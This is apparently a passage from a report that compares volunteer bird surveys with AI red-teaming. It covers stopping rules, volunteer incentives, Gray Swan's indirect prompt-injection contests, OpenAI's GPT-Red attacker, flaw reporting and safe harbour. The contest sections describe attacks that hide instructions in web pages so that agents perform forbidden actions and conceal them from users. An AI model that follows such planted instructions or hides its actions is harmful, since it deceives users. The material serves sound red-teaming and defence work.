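The estimates are most useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because this needs less accuracy than estimating how many failures remain. Lee and Böhme's rule is to stop when the estimated chance that the next report will reveal a new failure falls below a chosen threshold. At 10%, an organiser should expect to need about ten more reports to find a new failure, and at 2% about 50. If each report takes an hour of testing and reviewing, the time needed to find a new failure rises from about ten hours to about 50.

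An organiser can use the same figures to estimate how many more failures a longer event would find. In the original example, if each of the 20 missing failures appears in an average of one report per 200, another 200 reports should uncover about 13 of them. Ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond double the original sample size. Organisers can test the method by using the first half of an event to predict how many new failures the second half will find.

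Stopping when a test has gone some time without finding anything new is less reliable. AFL has a built-in rule that stops a test after a full cycle through its stored inputs without a new path. Böhme found that this rule would have stopped testing the security program OpenSSL after six hours, when AFL had found an average of 1,041 paths, but by 100 hours AFL had found 1,444. The same rule would have continued testing the video program past 48 hours, although by then almost nothing was left to find.

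An organiser could also make the estimate separately for each language or type of task. If 2% of further English reports and 25% of further Malay reports are likely to describe new failures, the next volunteers should work in Malay. When the estimate is low for every group, these testers have little left to find with their current methods. I would then bring in people with different skills before concluding that the model had few failures left.

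## Payment, legal protection and what volunteers add

New testers need time to learn the work, so an organiser has to give them a reason to come back. Many birdwatchers come back without pay. In 2024/25 they gave BTO 2,643,682 hours, according to BTO's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Financial Statements 2024/25*. BTO values this time at more than £54 million, or about £20 an hour. In the same year it spent £7.3 million on research and public engagement.

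Without volunteers, BTO would have done far less work rather than hired people for the same hours, so the £54 million is not money it saved. The hours are a better guide to the scale. BTO's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Financial Statements 2023/24* (2024) equates the 2,102,943 hours that volunteers gave in 2023 with 1,292 years of staff time. Volunteers also cost money to recruit, train and support.

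### Why birdwatchers keep counting

Greenwood bases his account of volunteers' motives on conversations with participants and on surveys from several countries. Nearly all the surveys recorded people's stated reasons for volunteering rather than their observed behaviour, and they contain little information about birdwatchers who never volunteer.

Most volunteers want to enjoy themselves. A survey gives them an excuse for a pastime that might otherwise seem frivolous. It is also a rest from paid work, because they have more control over when and how they do it. Greenwood therefore wants the rules to be only as strict as they must be to produce useful data.

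People also dislike having nothing to report. Most observers in a BTO survey of the Corn Bunting never saw one, so BTO asked them to record all the other buntings too. This made the work more interesting, and observers who found no Corn Buntings became more likely to send in their forms. A red-teaming organiser could ask for notes on minor faults, such as confusing answers, so that testers who find no serious failure still have a reason to submit the session.

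A task that bores one volunteer may be too hard for another, so Greenwood recommends running a range of surveys. People can then start with a simple one and move on as they gain confidence. He calls it "foolish and, perhaps, even wicked" to reject people because they lack a degree or the organiser doesn't know them. It is better to list the skills a survey needs, let people judge whether they have them, and invite those who don't to a training day.

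Written instructions have to be especially clear because volunteers may have no chance to ask questions. Greenwood advises organisers to show a draft to experienced volunteers and run a pilot. In a pilot for the 2007–2011 bird atlas, fieldworkers preferred to cover a few small squares thoroughly, but short visits to many squares gave better results. BTO learned which method to use and that it would have to explain the choice carefully.

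Volunteers want to hear what their records showed, preferably from someone they respect. Many resent it when an organisation sells data they gave for free, unless it explains why. Unpaid evaluators may feel the same if a company trains a commercial product on their conversations without telling them first.

Long surveys also need continuity. Greenwood thinks volunteers should keep recording when funding stops, even if nobody can analyse the results yet, because a gap in the records can't be filled later. AI testers can keep recording only while they have access to the model, so they depend on the developer unless the model's weights are available to download.

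Garden BirdWatch, a BTO scheme in which people record the birds in their gardens each week, gives a rough idea of how long volunteers stay. Over 30 years, 43,679 volunteers have contributed 10.6 million weekly observations. If each observation is one garden's list for one week, the average volunteer has sent in about 243 lists, enough for more than four and a half years. That average may include many people who gave up within a month and a few who have continued for decades.

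### Prize contests at Gray Swan Arena

The security company Gray Swan offers cash to testers who compete on its website, Gray Swan Arena, to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched the site on 20 October 2026 with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Contestants attempted indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read while it works, such as a web page.

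Contestants don't need a technical background, and the best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people belong to its online community. But agents are harder to attack than the chatbots of 2024, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. He thought the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged. The new site has beginners' challenges between major contests, training certificates, and a route for top performers into work on real products. This is close to Greenwood's advice on keeping birdwatchers involved.

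The company and its partners have published detailed accounts of two earlier contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
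| Contestants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models tested | 22 | 13 |

In both contests the prize money came to about $86 per contestant, or 10 to 15 cents per attempt. Since the prizes go to the leaders, most contestants probably earn little or nothing. Many must take part for reasons other than money, though they are not strictly unpaid evaluators.

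In the 2025 contest, an AI judge gave a quick verdict and contestants could appeal to experts at the British and American government AI institutes. In most scenarios of the later contest, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and an AI judge scored whether the agent's final message hid this from the user.

The later contest also had some of the controls that public events often lack. Gray Swan logged every attempt, including those that contestants never submitted for judging. It hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each contestant, to keep people from all focusing on one company's models. Most models attracted 130 to 160 contestants. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

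Contestants could still choose which scenarios to attack and how often, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of these each came from a single person.

### What prizes reward

The 2025 contest paid for the number of successes, for speed, and for breaking a model first. Paying per success encourages repetition. Suppose a contest pays $10 for each success, and a contestant can succeed 20 times an hour by rewording a known trick. If finding a new kind of failure takes ten hours, looking for one costs the contestant $2,000 in lost prizes, so a $500 bonus for originality would not be enough.

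Automated testers rewarded for successes can have the same problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated attackers collected 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same small model. Researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with attacks they had not seen. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other copy.

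The test was small, and the 40 tasks were known weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is partly because the attackers kept reusing a few tricks. Both programs had checks meant to ensure variety, but the checks compared wording, and one program could pass by changing capital letters. An organiser who wants to reward new failures therefore needs reviewers to group reports by the kind of failure rather than by the text of the prompt.

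For a small contest in 2025, Gray Swan had human judges award four $250 prizes to the attacks they found most interesting. It also shared the link in a way that reduced the advantage of fast entrants. This format rewards originality, but the results depend on the judges' tastes.

Rules on what qualifies for a reward also affect where people search. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 people who reported security flaws in the year to June 2026, compared with $17 million to 344 people the year before. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* attributes the growth partly to Microsoft accepting reports on more kinds of software and partly to the use of AI. So the increase does not show that Microsoft's products became less secure.

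OpenAI has raised its top reward, which is for exceptional, critical flaws, to nearly $172,000, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies that include AI in their reward schemes often accept only security flaws. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives bad mental health advice may therefore earn nothing.

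There is little evidence on whether payment makes testers better. Greenwood argues that amateur birdwatchers are on average less experienced than professionals, but no more likely to be careless or tired, and more likely to know the site. He also reports that some governments sent out biologists who could not identify the birds, and that some professionals invented data. These are anecdotes rather than a controlled comparison.

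Nobody seems to have compared paid and unpaid people on the same AI model and the same tasks. An organiser could randomly assign volunteers to receive an hourly fee, a prize for each success or nothing. The most useful measures would be distinct failures found per hour, the share of false reports, and how many people returned for a second event.

### Volunteers, experts and automated testers

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the largest measured difference between human and automated testers. It describes an AI attacker that OpenAI trained against a group of defending models, which learned to resist at the same time. OpenAI rebuilt Dziemian and colleagues' indirect prompt injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

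The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from skill and how much from effort, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind either figure. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each try would break 13% of scenarios after 14 tries at each, and 84% after 183. In the original contest, people could also choose which scenarios to attack, and GPT-5.1 was added only partway through. Still, automated testers have a real advantage in being able to make many more attempts than volunteers can.

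OpenAI has trained newer models on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. This shows that the model learned to resist GPT-Red, but not that it would resist an attacker using different methods. OpenAI still uses human testers alongside GPT-Red. According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a repost and so a weak source, the company accepts that it still needs people for attacks that use images or develop over several turns.

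People and programs also find some of the same attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack based on faked reasoning, but in 2025 Zou and colleagues had described human contestants using a similar one.

GPT-Red needs a defined goal, and every scenario in its training had a rule for what counted as a successful attack. Human testers can notice a problem that nobody has defined. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. The 2024 Singapore exercise depended on people who recognised stereotypes from their own countries.

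There is less evidence on how volunteers compare with paid experts at finding failures. Most of the measured differences, such as the one between experts and ordinary raters in the DICES study, are in how people judge failures.

Volunteers therefore seem most useful when they know something the developer doesn't, such as a language, a local prejudice or how people in their job use a chatbot. A program is cheaper and more consistent for repeating a fixed set of attacks on every new version of a model.

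### Microsoft's selected partners

In July 2026, Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which works with selected outsiders instead of inviting everyone. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that, through EXTRA, the company has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part directly in its red-teaming.

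Like the organisers of public events, Microsoft argues that an internal team can't cover everything, but its announcement doesn't measure what internal teams miss.

The gifts are modest and come without conditions. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's research group (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and New York University's Alignment Research Group received the same amount (NYU, 2026). If all 18 gifts were this size, they would total $450,000.

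Researchers who receive the money in advance have no reason to collect easy successes, and they can study problems that would never win a contest. But each laboratory chooses its own questions and methods, so nobody can combine their results as BTO combines counts from thousands of squares. Microsoft also decides whom to fund. Even when a gift has no conditions, a laboratory that hopes for another may hesitate to embarrass the company.

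### Terms of service, bans and distressing material

Contestants and invited partners have permission to attack a model, but someone who finds a failure on their own might not. Longpre and Appel explain that a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and that a broad reading of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws.

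A ban is a serious threat to a volunteer who uses the same account for work. This threat also biases the reports, because cautious people will stop before they find anything serious, while those who continue may be unusually confident or have less to lose.

A tester who finds a failure may not know where to send it. Many companies offer only an email address, which gives the tester no good way to stay anonymous or follow what happens to the report. Some researchers never report what they find, and others tell only one developer even though several have the same problem.

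Some testers and reviewers also have to read distressing material, such as the threats or racist abuse a chatbot produces when an attack works. Matching raters to the group under attack, as in Google's STAR project, can improve the verdicts, but it also means asking the people most likely to be hurt to read the abuse. An organiser should at least describe the material before people sign up, let them refuse a topic or stop at any time, and give reviewers breaks. If many people then avoid a topic, the organiser should report how little testing it received instead of treating the lack of reports as good news.

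### Flaw reports and legal protection

In 2025 Longpre, Appel and 32 others proposed a system for dealing with failures that outsiders find. It borrows from software security, where companies have more experience of working with independent researchers. The proposal has four main elements:

- A standard flaw report. It identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it breaks. For a harmful answer, it should also say how often relevant prompts produce one.
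- Legal protection, often called a safe harbour. A company promises not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules for testing.
- Rewards for reporting flaws, including safety problems as well as security ones.
- A coordination centre that receives reports and passes them to every organisation affected.

Like a count of reruns, the frequency figure would tell an analyst much more than a single screenshot.

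The argument for a coordination centre depends on whether flaws carry over from one company's model to another's. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running 2,679 successful attacks against all the models in their contest. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A flaw found in a well-protected model is therefore especially likely to affect other developers' models, although 44 attacks is a small sample.

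Companies have made the most visible progress on legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reports that companies adopting it agree not to take legal action and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. They can advertise this on their HackerOne profiles.

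The scheme is voluntary, so it protects a tester only against companies that have joined. It fills a gap in US policy. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but CyberScoop notes that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. A test for racial bias, for instance, may not count as security research. Volunteers should check whether a company's promise covers account bans as well as lawsuits.

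There seems to have been less progress on the standard report and the coordination centre. Gray Swan does part of the centre's job for its own contests. It sends each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and gives the full data to the British and American government institutes. Someone who finds a failure outside a contest has no equivalent service.

### Nest sites and unfixed failures

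Bird recorders keep some nest sites secret because egg collectors or people who persecute birds of prey could use the information. The observer, who may be the only person who knows about a nest, first decides whether to report it. If they do, the organisation that holds the record decides how precisely to publish the location. It can show a 10-km square instead of a particular wood and still include the pair in the national total.

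With AI failures, the developer or the contest organiser usually decides what to publish. Gray Swan published success rates for every model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, but released only 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 had worked on Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, and none had worked on models whose weights companies keep private. Gray Swan also runs private contests in which vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements, so they can't decide for themselves whether to publish. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases to prevent attackers from using it.

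There is good reason to delay publishing an attack that still works, especially if it works on several companies' models. The case for secrecy weakens once developers have fixed the failure, whereas a nest site may need protection for decades. Failures can also damage developers' reputations, which gives them a motive for secrecy that bird recorders seldom have.

To protect users, an organiser can publish the number of attempts and the kinds and severity of failures but withhold the prompts. Before the event, the organiser and the developer should also agree on a date after which testers may publish the details, and on who can extend it. Otherwise, a developer could delay publication indefinitely by leaving the failure unfixed.
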